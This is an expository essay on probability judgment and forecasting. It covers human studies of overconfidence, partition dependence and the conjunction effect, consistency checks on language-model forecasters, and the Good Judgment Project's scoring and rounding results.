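Hu and Simmons come closer to comparing yes/no and interval judgments about the future. In their first study, 511 people predicted the winners of four professional football games two days ahead. On average, they gave their picks a 68.9% chance of being right, and they were right 59.5% of the time. Each person also gave either a 90% interval or a distribution for the margin of victory. In the second study, fans guessed a team's score and gave their guess a 60.5% chance of being within five points, but it was that close only 37.7% of the time. The overconfidence was about 9 percentage points for picking a winner and 23 for guessing a score within five points.

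The second figure complicates the contrast between formats. The fans answered a yes/no question, whether a score would be within five points of their guess, yet they were badly overconfident. Unlike the judges in Hansson and colleagues' experiment, they were judging an interval built around their own guess. The naïve sampling model allows for this, because if people use the same few cases to make a guess and to judge it, nothing corrects the error. A yes/no question seems to protect people from overprecision only when the threshold or range isn't based on their own guess.

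Four games per study are too few to estimate the size of either gap reliably, since a single upset that nobody foresaw could lower the share of correct winners by up to 25 percentage points. Another of Hu and Simmons's studies avoids that problem by comparing two equally difficult wordings. Some people predicted the percentage of respondents who held a preference and estimated their chance of being within five points. Others predicted how many of ten randomly chosen respondents held it and estimated their chance of being exactly right. Both groups succeeded about one time in six, but the second group's estimates of their chance were about 4 percentage points higher.

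## Splitting outcomes into categories and adding detail to scenarios

Haran and colleagues found that people spread their probability differently over the same temperatures when shown twenty bins instead of ten. A list of possible answers has a similar effect when the answers aren't numbers. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start. Its seven branches included the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and the last was "all other problems". People estimated each branch's share of failures and gave the last one 7.8% on average.

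A second group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism, to which the first group had given a total of 39.0%. Those failures belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose to only 14.0%. People mostly added the missing percentage to the branches they could still see, and experienced mechanics made the same kind of error.

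### Why parts can add up to more than the whole

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general account of such results in *Support Theory* (1994). In their theory, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability that A is true rather than B is

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

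People give a whole category no more support than they give its parts in total when they consider them one by one, because when they judge the whole they overlook some parts or don't think about them vividly. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people estimated a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. Other people judged the parts separately and gave heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and all other natural causes 33%, a total of 73%.

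Under the formula, the probabilities of A and "not A" always add up to one because both are calculated from the same two amounts of support, but the probabilities of three outcomes may not. Suppose that three outcomes are equally likely and each has a support of 1, but the vague description "not A" has a support of 1.6 instead of the other two outcomes' total of 2. Someone who judges A on its own gives it a probability of 1/2.6, or 38%. If she judges the other two outcomes the same way, the three probabilities add up to 115%. She would pass any test that compared a yes/no question with its negation, even though she overestimates all three outcomes.

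Adding detail to a description can raise or lower the probability people give it. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) reviews experiments in which people judged death by homicide less likely than death by homicide from an acquaintance or a stranger. But when the longer description named an unlikely example followed by "or any other", people gave it a lower probability than the short one. People's answers therefore depend on which details the question writer includes, as well as how many.

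### A pull toward equal probabilities

Overlooking parts of a category is a good explanation for errors about car faults and causes of death, but not about temperatures, since nobody forgets that "above 20°C" includes 22°C. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, suggest that people start by giving every listed category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. This produces partition dependence, because the starting probability depends on the number of categories. Wording alone can change how many categories people have in mind. Busemeyer and colleagues cite a finding that people give a higher probability when asked whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day next week than when asked whether the hottest day next week will be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, Sunday or not, and the second suggests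 seven.

A weighted average is a simple way to describe the pull. If an event covers k of the N listed categories, and w is the weight on equal shares, then

Judged probability = (1 − w) × belief + w × k/N

Suppose w is a quarter and a forecaster believes there is a 10% chance that petrol will cost more than $4.50. On a yes/no question, k/N is one half, and she answers 20%. If "above $4.50" is one of ten ranges, she answers 10%. If the question writer then splits that range into four, making thirteen ranges in all, her total for prices above $4.50 rises to 15%.

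If her beliefs are right on average, she seems to overestimate rare events by ten points in the yes/no format and to be perfectly calibrated in the ten-range format. Her discrimination isn't affected if every question has the same format, because the pull doesn't change the order of her probabilities. A test that mixes formats can change the order. For example, she might give 11.5% to a range she believes has a 12% chance, and 20% to the yes/no event she believes has a 10% chance.

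The pull toward equal shares is sometimes reasonable. Question writers tend to put their ranges around values they consider plausible, so the list contains some information, and an overprecise forecaster may score better by leaning toward equal shares. But two different probabilities for the same event can't both be right.

*How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) tested for partition dependence in four sets of market data. A market might remove the effect, since a trader who notices a wrong price can profit from it. In the laboratory, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sports and weather events. The researchers divided the possible values of each quantity into four intervals, then combined the two lowest for one group of traders and the two highest for another, so each group had three contracts.

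The Journalist's Resource summary of the paper gives prices for one contract on the temperature in Münster, Germany. Traders who saw the top two intervals separately paid 0.354 for 20 to 23.9°C and 0.496 for 24°C or more, a total of 0.850. Traders who saw them combined paid 0.707. On average, the total of the separate prices exceeded the combined price by 0.149 for weather, 0.229 for sports and 0.267 for finance.

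These gaps are large compared with the 0.333 that would result if traders knew nothing and priced all three contracts equally, paying two thirds in total for the two separate intervals and one third for the combined one. In the weighted average above, the gap is w/3, where w is the weight on equal shares, so that weight is about 45% for weather and 80% for finance. The setting probably made the effect stronger than it would be in an ordinary market. Trading was brief, and each group traded only its own version, so nobody could buy the combined contract cheaply and sell the two separate ones for more.

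The other three datasets are closer to real markets, but all except one, a further experiment, are less well controlled. In that experiment, 456 people bet for several weeks on basketball and football teams. The probabilities they stated for separate intervals added up to more than the probability they stated for the combined interval, by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. In 153 markets on economic statistics, prices predicted the statistics adequately but leaned toward equal probabilities. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* reports that the traders included well-informed people at major financial institutions. In the last dataset, which covered nine years of horse races, bettors overestimated long shots more when fewer horses ran. Partition dependence predicts this, since an equal share is 20% among five horses and only 8% among twelve. Sonnemann and colleagues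 concede that a specialised theory might explain any one of the four results, but argue that no rival theory explains them all.

### Scenarios that gain probability from detail

A question writer can also add detail to the event itself. Each added condition should lower the event's probability or leave it unchanged, because the event then requires that condition too. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested this in 1982 on 115 participants at an international congress on forecasting, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

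Psychologists call this the conjunction effect. Their best-known example is a description of Linda, a liberal philosophy student. Busemeyer and colleagues report that 85% of 142 people thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. People can also make the error of rating "A or B" as less likely than A alone. In another experiment with Linda, people gave an average probability of 0.83 to "feminist" but 0.60 to "feminist or bank teller".

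One reply is that people answer a different question from the one the researchers had in mind. Listeners normally assume that a speaker chooses words for a reason, so someone who sees "bank teller" next to "bank teller and feminist" may take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. This must explain some of the answers, but not all of them, since the error rate stays high when the list also includes "bank teller and not a feminist", and people make the same error when they bet or when researchers pay them for correct answers. People make more errors when they rank events than when they rate each one, and Busemeyer and colleagues think that an apparent benefit of asking about frequencies was partly due to this difference.

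The psychologist Gigerenzer argued in 1991 that most such errors don't violate probability theory. He defends a view on which the theory is about frequencies and doesn't apply to whether one particular woman is a bank teller. But forecasters can hardly use this defence, because they routinely give probabilities for single events and accept scores for them.

Conversational habits also explain less of the diplomatic example. Each analyst saw only one version, so nothing in the question about a break alone suggested that it meant a break without an invasion. Some analysts who saw the version with the invasion may have estimated how likely a break would be if the Soviet Union invaded, but if many had, their average would probably have been far above 0.47%. More likely, the invasion gave them a reason for a break that the other group hadn't thought of. In that case, the detail improved their thinking,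 and the other group's average of 0.14% was too low. The two averages are logically inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is wrong.

Outcomes also wouldn't quickly show which forecast was better. If 0.14% was correct, it would take about 4,000 independent questions about similarly rare events to show from Brier scores that 0.47% was too high, by the formula used earlier for comparing two forecasters. A yes/no test of ordinary length therefore doesn't noticeably reward or penalize this kind of overfitting to detail.

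Philip Tetlock found a related problem in experiments described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had specialists work through scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, breaking broad possibilities into more specific ones. Planners recommend this exercise to make people more open-minded. The experts found so many of the scenarios plausible that their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The effect was strongest among those he called foxes, who draw on many ideas rather than one big theory and were otherwise his better forecasters.

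### AI systems that choose between labels

Researchers have recently run similar tests on AI systems, mostly with classification tasks, in which the system decides which label fits a text or an image. The right answer is already fixed, so the results show whether a system's probabilities are consistent with each other but not how well it forecasts.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 texts, each with three mutually exclusive possible labels. For example, a hypothesis might follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. They tested Jev, a commercial system that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight language model, by asking separately whether each label applied. Jev's three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than one for 159 of the 160 texts. Qwen's added up to 0.71 on average.

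Jev's average for a single label was therefore 38%, when consistency requires one third. A pull toward one half, the even split between yes and no, would explain this. The same pull would lower the probability of the other two labels together, which should average two thirds. Jev's average was 4.3 points too low when Li and colleagues asked whether the label was "either B or C", but 0.7 points too high when they asked whether it was "not A", which means the same. Neither the pull nor support theory explains this difference, since support theory predicts a higher probability for the explicit "B or C" than for the vague "not A".

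Qwen's low total depends on how the researchers obtained its probabilities. They used the probability that the model's next word would be "yes" rather than "no". When they had Qwen write down a probability instead, its average for a single label was 34%, which makes a total of about 1.03. Depending on which total they saw, readers could conclude that Qwen badly underestimates each label or that it has almost no such bias. The sum of its written probabilities for a label and its negation still differed from 100% by an average of 12 points, compared with 29 points for the next-word method and 6 for Jev.

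Merging options can change the probabilities more than asking about them separately does. In *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, Noh, Hong and Kang (2026) gave multiple-choice questions about images to models that return a probability for each option. One question asked where a guitar was relative to a dog, and the smallest model gave 98% to the correct answer, "upper left". When the researchers merged "upper left" with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option 31% and picked "center" instead. Across 3,427 merged options, this model gave the merged option an average of 11.5 percentage points less than the sum of its parts. For 31% of them, it gave the merged option at least 5 points less than one of the parts alone, the same kind of error people make in the Linda problem.

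A pull toward equal shares can't explain the guitar example. Only two options remained after the merger, so the pull would have been toward 50%, not down to 31%. Noh and colleagues found that averaging the parts' probabilities predicted a merged option's probability better than adding them did. The model seems to respond to how well the whole phrase fits the picture, and "bottom right" makes it fit worse.

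Ordinary calibration tests can miss this fault. Noh and colleagues compared several ways of training the model further. One used only the original questions, while their own method also used questions with regrouped options. The two resulting models had calibration errors of 1.9 and 1.7 points and almost equal Brier scores. But when the options were regrouped, the first model's answers differed by 14.4 points from what its original answers implied, and the second model's differed by 5.8.

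### Consistency checks on forecasts

Similar checks are useful for forecasts because researchers can run them before the outcome is known. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used yes/no questions from forecasting platforms and others that a language model wrote from news articles. They used a model to build sets of logically linked questions, such as A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". The forecasting model answered each question separately, and the researchers checked the answers against ten consistency rules.

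To measure how far a set of answers breaks a rule, they calculated how much a trader could be sure of earning from it. The trader may change the forecaster's probabilities. If she changes one from p to p′, she earns ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, which is the change in the log score. Suppose a model gives 50% to one party winning an election and 60% to the same party not winning. The trader lowers these to about 45% and 55%. If the party wins, she loses 0.107 on one question and gains 0.117 on the other. If it doesn't win, she gains 0.096 and loses 0.086. She earns about 0.01 either way. For an event and its negation with stated probabilities p and q, the largest profit she can guarantee is

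Profit = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Paleka and colleagues counted a set of answers as a failure if the profit was at least 0.01. The measure is stricter for answers near 0% or 100%. The sum of 89% and 1% is also ten points away from 100%, but those answers allow a profit of 0.057.

They then compared each model's average profit with its Brier score on questions whose outcomes were known. A positive correlation in the table means that less consistent models tended to forecast worse. The last column gives the failure rates of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

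| Rule | Correlation, platform questions | Correlation, news questions | o1-mini failures (platform, news) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 58%, 52% |
| Same probability after rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 | 56%, 53% |
| P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 0.51 | 0.21 | 27%, 18% |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | 65%, 57% |
| P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 24%, 23% |
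| P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 | 48%, 48% |
| P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | 60%, 63% |
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | 41%, 66% |
| The same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 | 30%, 54% |
| P(A) = average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chance of each | 0.20 | −0.11 | 47%, 45% |

The rules for conditional probabilities had the most consistent link with accuracy, perhaps partly because they are hard to satisfy without knowing anything. A model that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, including the one for negation, but it fails both conditional rules because they involve multiplying probabilities, and 50% of 50% is 25%.

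The conjunction effect breaks the rule for "A and B", and o1-mini failed that check about a quarter of the time. It failed most of the other checks more often, but many of those require an exact match, while this rule only sets limits. The cut-off also hides errors about rare events. If one forecaster had given both of the analysts' average answers, 0.14% for a break and 0.47% for an invasion and a break, the guaranteed profit would have been about 0.001, so the best-known inconsistency among professional forecasters would have passed the check.

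Combined over all ten rules, the correlation was 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Paleka and colleagues tested eight models, with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and excluded versions that forecast worse than always answering 50%. Some of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. Error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, correlated with the Brier scores only somewhat less strongly, at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure, based on how many standard deviations the answers lie from a consistent set, gave higher correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

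Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o mini answer linked questions, then adjusted its forecasts so that no one could make a guaranteed profit by betting against them. The adjusted forecasts did better on the enforced consistency rules, but not reliably better on other rules or in accuracy, as measured by Brier score. Consistency checks are therefore more useful for detecting poor forecasts than as a training target.

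In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) applied a similar idea to newer models and to a number divided into ranges. They gave fifteen models a stock's returns over the previous 60 days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked fourteen separate questions, covering each range and every combination of ranges. In one set of answers, the two middle ranges got 40.00% and 38.33%, a total of 78.33%, but the range that combined them got 81.67%. Support theory predicts the opposite, that the parts will total more than the whole. To measure inconsistency, they calculated how to make all the answers consistent while keeping the largest change to any one answer as small as possible. The measure is the size of that largest change, which in this example is 1.1 percentage points, a third of the 3.34-point gap.

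By that measure, the models ranged from 0.2 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 for Mistral Small 3.2, while their Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the actual returns in training, which could have improved their Brier scores. Daily returns are also so unpredictable that a good forecaster can barely beat a poor one, which makes it easier to separate models by consistency than by accuracy. Consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, because a model that was certain of the same wrong range every time would be perfectly consistent.

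The inconsistency largely came from asking the questions one at a time. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen questions to GPT-OSS-120B in a single prompt, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Repeating the separate questions and averaging the answers helped only a little, since 95% of the answers were identical each time. Showing every range in one question is therefore better for getting a usable forecast, but it hides inconsistencies that separate yes/no questions would reveal, which is a drawback when testing whether the model's forecasts are stable.

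### News as added detail

Forecasting systems usually search for news before they answer, which also adds detail. Unlike an extra condition in a scenario, news can be real evidence, so a model should often change its forecast in response. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) tested whether such changes help. They gave four models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) 150 yes/no questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The models answered both without news and with up to ten news excerpts dated before the question. Each topic had 25 questions, so the four models gave 100 answers per topic in each condition.

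| Topic | Correct without news | Correct with news |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 |
| Total (of 600) | 382 | 373 |

News made almost no difference overall. It seemed to help with finance and sports and hurt with technology and entertainment, but each topic had only 25 separate questions. If all four models changed their answers on the same three or four questions, that alone could produce the largest difference in the table.

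Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but some of these are suspect because of the answer format. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly without news, yet its Brier score on them was 0.40. If its stated probabilities had always agreed with its yes or no, each right answer would have added at most 0.25 to the total and each wrong one at most 1, for an average of no more than 0.34. Karkar and Chopra asked for a yes or no and a "confidence" between 0 and 1, and the models' answers seem to use that number in two ways. One published example pairs "no" with 0.34, which looks like the probability of yes, and another pairs it with 0.85, which looks like confidence in the no. Asking for the probability of yes would have avoided the ambiguity.

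Karkar and Chopra use the models' written reasoning to identify three ways in which news turned right answers into wrong ones. The first is recency bias. When asked whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 on 13 June 2025, a model without news answered no (0.34). With articles about record highs and an index near 6,000, it answered yes (0.54). This resembles the extrapolated growth trends that Merrill and colleagues study. The second is giving rumours too much weight. A model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China were unlikely to exceed 150% by the end of June, but changed its answer when given headlines that described such a rise as likely. The third is definition drift, in which news changes how the model interprets the question. In a question about applications to MATS, a model correctly interpreted MATS as an academic programme, but with news it interpreted it as the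 Mid-America Trucking Show.

Definition drift is plainly an error, whatever the outcome. The share-index example is much weaker evidence of overfitting to detail. If the model's distribution were normal with a fixed width, moving from 34% to 54% would mean raising its centre by half a standard deviation, which may have been a reasonable response to the news. The change counts as a reversal only because the probability crossed 50%, and a score for the full distribution would have changed much less. Karkar and Chopra also chose their examples from cases where news made forecasts worse, although in finance it corrected more answers than it made wrong.

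Another problem with old questions is that a search may return articles published after the event. Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that such leaks make it hard to trust forecasting tests. Karkar and Chopra found some late articles and removed them. Any that remained would probably have made news look more helpful than it was, so leaks probably don't explain the losses in technology and entertainment.

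Consistency checks can test the effect of news without waiting for outcomes or choosing examples. When Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the company's name and a recent headline about it, its fourteen answers became much less consistent. A headline can justify changing the forecasts, but they should remain consistent with each other. Irrelevant remarks had a similar effect. Consistency fell when the person asking mentioned having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%, and it fell most after a remark about an uninformed gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

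## The Good Judgment Project: ordered categories and rounded probabilities

Researchers can check consistency before an event, but they need outcomes to measure calibration and discrimination. One large set of human forecasts with known outcomes comes from a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Five university-based groups recruited volunteers and submitted daily probabilities for world events. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) report in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* that after two years one group, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

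The tournament mixed question types. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the 199 questions of the first two years. Most were yes/no, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Others had three to five answers, or asked how likely an event was under each of two conditions. In *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, Merkle and Hartman (2018) analysed 76 of the tournament's questions. About 70% had two options, 21% had four, and the rest had three or five. In 21% of the questions, or about 16, the options had a natural order, as numerical ranges do.

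IARPA scored every forecast with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. It averaged each question's daily scores and then averaged across questions, so a question that stayed open for months counted no more than one that closed within a week.

### Near misses and far misses

The ordinary Brier score ignores the order of the options, so it stays the same if a forecaster swaps the probabilities of two wrong ranges. For ordered questions, Merkle and Hartman use a version that looks at the cuts between ranges. With M ranges there are M − 1 cuts. At each one, F is the total probability the forecaster gave to the ranges below the cut, and D is 1 if the outcome was below it and 0 if not:

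Ordered Brier score = (1/(M − 1)) Σ (Fₘ − Dₘ)²

This is the ranked probability score, averaged over the cuts. It treats each cut as a yes/no question, as CRPS treats every point on a continuous scale.

Suppose a question divides the price of Brent crude oil into four ranges, and the price ends above $110. Forecaster C knows nothing and gives each range 25%. D thinks the price will most likely be $100–110, the range just below the correct one. E swaps D's probabilities for that range and the lowest one.

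| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $90 | 25% | 0% | 60% |
| $90–100 | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| $100–110 | 25% | 60% | 0% |
| Above $110 (correct) | 25% | 30% | 30% |
| Ordinary Brier score | 0.750 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Squared gap at $90 | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.360 |
| Squared gap at $100 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 0.490 |
| Squared gap at $110 | 0.563 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Ordered Brier score | 0.292 | 0.167 | 0.447 |

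Lower is better for both scores. D gave the correct range more probability than C did and put most of the rest on a range next to it, yet C has the better ordinary Brier score. The ordinary score penalizes D heavily for putting 60% on a single wrong range, no matter how close that range is to the correct one. The ordered score rates D better than C and also distinguishes D from E.

Ordered scoring can also reduce the penalty when the outcome falls just outside the range a forecaster thought most likely. One yes/no question in the tournament was whether a clash involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone before the end of 2011. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged a Brier score of 1.44 on the question, about the same as a constant forecast of 15%, while untrained people working alone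 did slightly better at 1.31. If the question had instead offered the ranges 0, 1–9, 10–99 and 100 or more deaths, a forecast of 85% for no deaths and 15% for 1–9 would have been wrong at only one of the three cuts between ranges. Its ordered score would have been 0.24, or 0.48 after doubling to match the 0-to-2 scale.

Jose, Nau and Winkler (2009), in *Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation*, call this property sensitivity to distance. They constructed families of scoring rules that have it and are still strictly proper, so a forecaster can't improve her expected score by shading her probabilities toward the middle. Their rules can also measure a forecast against a chosen baseline distribution, which is useful because an uninformed forecaster often wouldn't give every category the same probability. For example, few people would consider an oil price below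 $20 as likely as one near today's price.

Researchers disagree about whether a score should count distance. *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (2021) argues against using the ranked probability score for matches, where a draw lies between a home win and an away win. In two simulation experiments, the log score outperformed both the ranked probability score and the ordinary Brier score. The log score uses only the probability given to what happened, so in the oil example it ranks D above C (−1.20 against −1.39) but gives D and E the same score. Over many questions it would usually distinguish D from E, because the price would sometimes land in the range that D thought likely and E thought impossible. Counting distance therefore helps most when there are few questions, and even then it may not be the best way to find the better forecaster.

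The ordered score also depends on how the question writer divides the answers into ranges. Suppose the writer splits off a fifth range, above $150, and C, D and E all give it no chance. If the price ends between $110 and $150, all three are exactly right at the new cut. The score now averages over four cuts instead of three, so D's falls from 0.167 to 0.125 even though her forecast hasn't changed. The ranking stays the same, but someone comparing average scores on four-range and five-range questions could mistake the effect of the extra cut for better judgment.

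### Calibration and discrimination in the tournament

Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts that 2,860 people made on 344 questions over three years. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, and by 1 point among people who were trained and worked in teams. People are much more overconfident when they produce intervals. The format probably isn't the only reason for the difference, since these forecasters were volunteers who practised for months and regularly saw their scores.

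Mellers and colleagues found that a training module of about 45 minutes improved both calibration and discrimination, and that working in teams improved discrimination in both years. They put the top 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into elite teams. In the second year, the superforecasters did better than trained members of ordinary teams on both measures. Superforecasters later became the human baseline on ForecastBench, a test for language models.

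Forecasts of 100% were the least well calibrated. Those made in the first fifth of the period a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the last fifth. Mellers and colleagues attribute this to people not updating their forecasts.

The calibration curves cover only yes/no questions, and they start at 50% because they plot confidence in whichever answer the forecaster thought more likely. This can hide a tendency to overestimate the probability of "yes". Suppose a forecaster says 20% for events that happen 10% of the time and, equally often, 80% for events that happen 70% of the time. Both forecasts are ten points too high. But the curves treat her 20% forecasts as 80% confidence in "no", which is right 90% of the time. Combined with her 80% forecasts, which are right 70% of the time, they make her look perfectly calibrated at 80%.

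Merkle and Hartman included multi-category questions. Murphy's decomposition requires every question to have the same options, so they added dummy options with zero probability to questions that had fewer. They then shuffled the order of the options 100 times and averaged the results. Of the four forecasting systems they compared, the one with the best discrimination (0.607) had the worst calibration error (0.198) and the worst Brier score (0.353). The system with the best Brier score (0.320) ranked second on discrimination and third on calibration.

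Shuffling changes what discrimination means, as Merkle and Hartman acknowledge. A forecaster who says 20% on every yes/no question in a set where 20% resolve Yes has no discrimination in the usual sense. But shuffling turns about half of her forecasts into 80% forecasts for "no", which come true 80% of the time. Each group's rate is then 0.3 away from the new overall rate of 0.5, so she gets a discrimination score of 2 × 0.3², or 0.18, for knowing the base rate.

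None of these results compares yes/no questions with ordered ones. Moore and colleagues' overall figures combine all 344 questions, Merkle and Hartman pool the question types, and Mellers and colleagues' curves leave out the multi-category questions. Merkle and Hartman's sample had only about 16 ordered questions, so a separate estimate for them would have been imprecise. In *An IRT forecasting model*, Bo, Budescu and colleagues fitted a model to Good Judgment data that estimates how difficult each question is and how well the question separates good forecasters from poor ones. Averaging the second estimate by question type could show whether ordered questions separate them better.

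### Rounding the probabilities

The scale on which people state probabilities can be fine or coarse, however many outcomes a question has. Even on a yes/no question, a forecaster might choose among 101 whole percentages or among a few phrases such as "likely" and "unlikely". Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, describe how a coarse scale can mislead. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately thought the planned Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. They wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance", and he took this to mean the odds were good.

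Many analysts avoid putting numbers on forecasts because they think world politics is too complex for that precision. If they are right, rounding a forecast should do no harm and might even help by making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 tournament forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes/no questions. They left out multi-category questions because including them would have complicated the rounding.

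The researchers divided the probability scale into bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three equal bins, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. They then calculated how much this rounding worsened a group's average Brier score on each question. Two bins correspond to phrases such as "we assess", which only imply that something is probably true, and three correspond to low, moderate and high confidence. US intelligence guidelines have used seven bins, either of equal width or with narrower bins at the ends. The table gives the average increase in Brier score, with the median in brackets.

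| Forecasters | 2 bins | 3 bins | 7 equal bins | 7 bins, narrower at the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 31.4% (22.1%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.7% (0.9%) |
| Untrained individuals | 15.0% (9.9%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.6%) |
| Trained groups | 48.6% (30.1%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 0.8% (0.9%) |
| Superforecasters | 562.0% (141.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 40.4% (10.2%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

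The superforecasters' losses look so large partly because their scores were already very low. Friedman and colleagues use the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1, and the superforecasters' median was 0.032. With two bins, the lowest possible forecast is 25%, so nobody can score below 0.0625 on a question. If a superforecaster said 2% and the event didn't happen, rounding would raise her score from 0.0004 to 0.0625, about 156 times as high.

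The effect of rounding on a score depends heavily on how close the forecast is to 0% or 100%. If the true probability is p and rounding changes the forecast from p to r, the expected Brier score rises from p(1 − p) by (p − r)². With seven equal bins, rounding a correct forecast of 45% to 50% makes the expected score only 1% worse, but rounding a correct forecast of 1% to 7.1% makes it 38% worse. This is why the seven-bin version with narrower bins at the ends worsens superforecasters' scores so much less than seven equal bins do. When Friedman and colleagues examined the forecasts in each of the seven equal bins separately, rounding worsened the superforecasters' scores by an average of 1.8% in the middle bin and 85.8% in the two end bins.

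Most people didn't use the ends of the scale so well. Extra precision there is only useful if the forecaster can tell a 1% chance from a 5% chance. Across all forecasters, rounding the forecasts in the end bins made the average Brier score 3.4% worse but improved the median by 0.5%. Under the log score, which penalizes confident errors more, rounding improved the average by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%. This fits the finding that forecasts of 100% were often wrong.

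To find where precision stopped helping, Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of bins at which rounding no longer caused a statistically significant loss of accuracy. This number averaged 6.1 across questions and was more than seven for 42% of them. For individual superforecasters it averaged 11.3, or steps of about nine percentage points. Friedman and colleagues' regression implies a little under four bins for an otherwise average forecaster who is not a superforecaster.

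These numbers tend to be higher for people who answer more questions, even if they aren't more skilled, because small losses are easier to detect with more data. The numbers are therefore not limits on what people can distinguish. Friedman and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of having more data from the benefit of experience. Superforecasters still needed about 5.6 more bins than others after the regression controlled for the number of questions answered, training and several other factors.

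About three quarters of all forecasts were multiples of five. People who more often avoided multiples of ten didn't lose significantly more accuracy when their forecasts were rounded, so precise-looking numbers weren't a sign of useful precision. Training and teamwork did predict larger losses from rounding, but education and numeracy didn't once the regression accounted for Brier scores.

The study rounded forecasts that people had already made as percentages. It didn't have some people answer with percentages and others with phrases, so it doesn't show whether a coarse scale would have changed how they thought. Someone choosing between 40% and 45% may consider evidence that she would ignore if her only choices were "likely" and "unlikely".

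### Finer answers or finer questions

The rounding result supports using more precise probabilities, at least for skilled forecasters. It doesn't show that questions with more outcomes are better, because every question in the study had two. Someone may be able to tell a 30% chance that oil will pass $100 from a 40% chance without having a good idea of how likely it is to pass $120. The experiments on intervals suggest that this is true of many people.

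A similar test could work for the ranges in a question. A researcher would merge neighbouring ranges, divide each merged probability equally among the ranges it came from, and score both versions at the original cuts. If D's oil forecast is merged into two ranges, below and above $100, her probabilities become 5%, 5%, 45% and 45%. If her original probabilities were right, her expected ordered score would worsen from 0.100 to 0.108. With the price above $110, however, the merged version happens to score better, 0.105 against 0.167, so the test would need many questions. If merging didn't worsen scores on average, the forecasters' finer distinctions would have added nothing. Friedman and colleagues suggest extending their method to quantities such as the cost of a policy, but they didn't test any.

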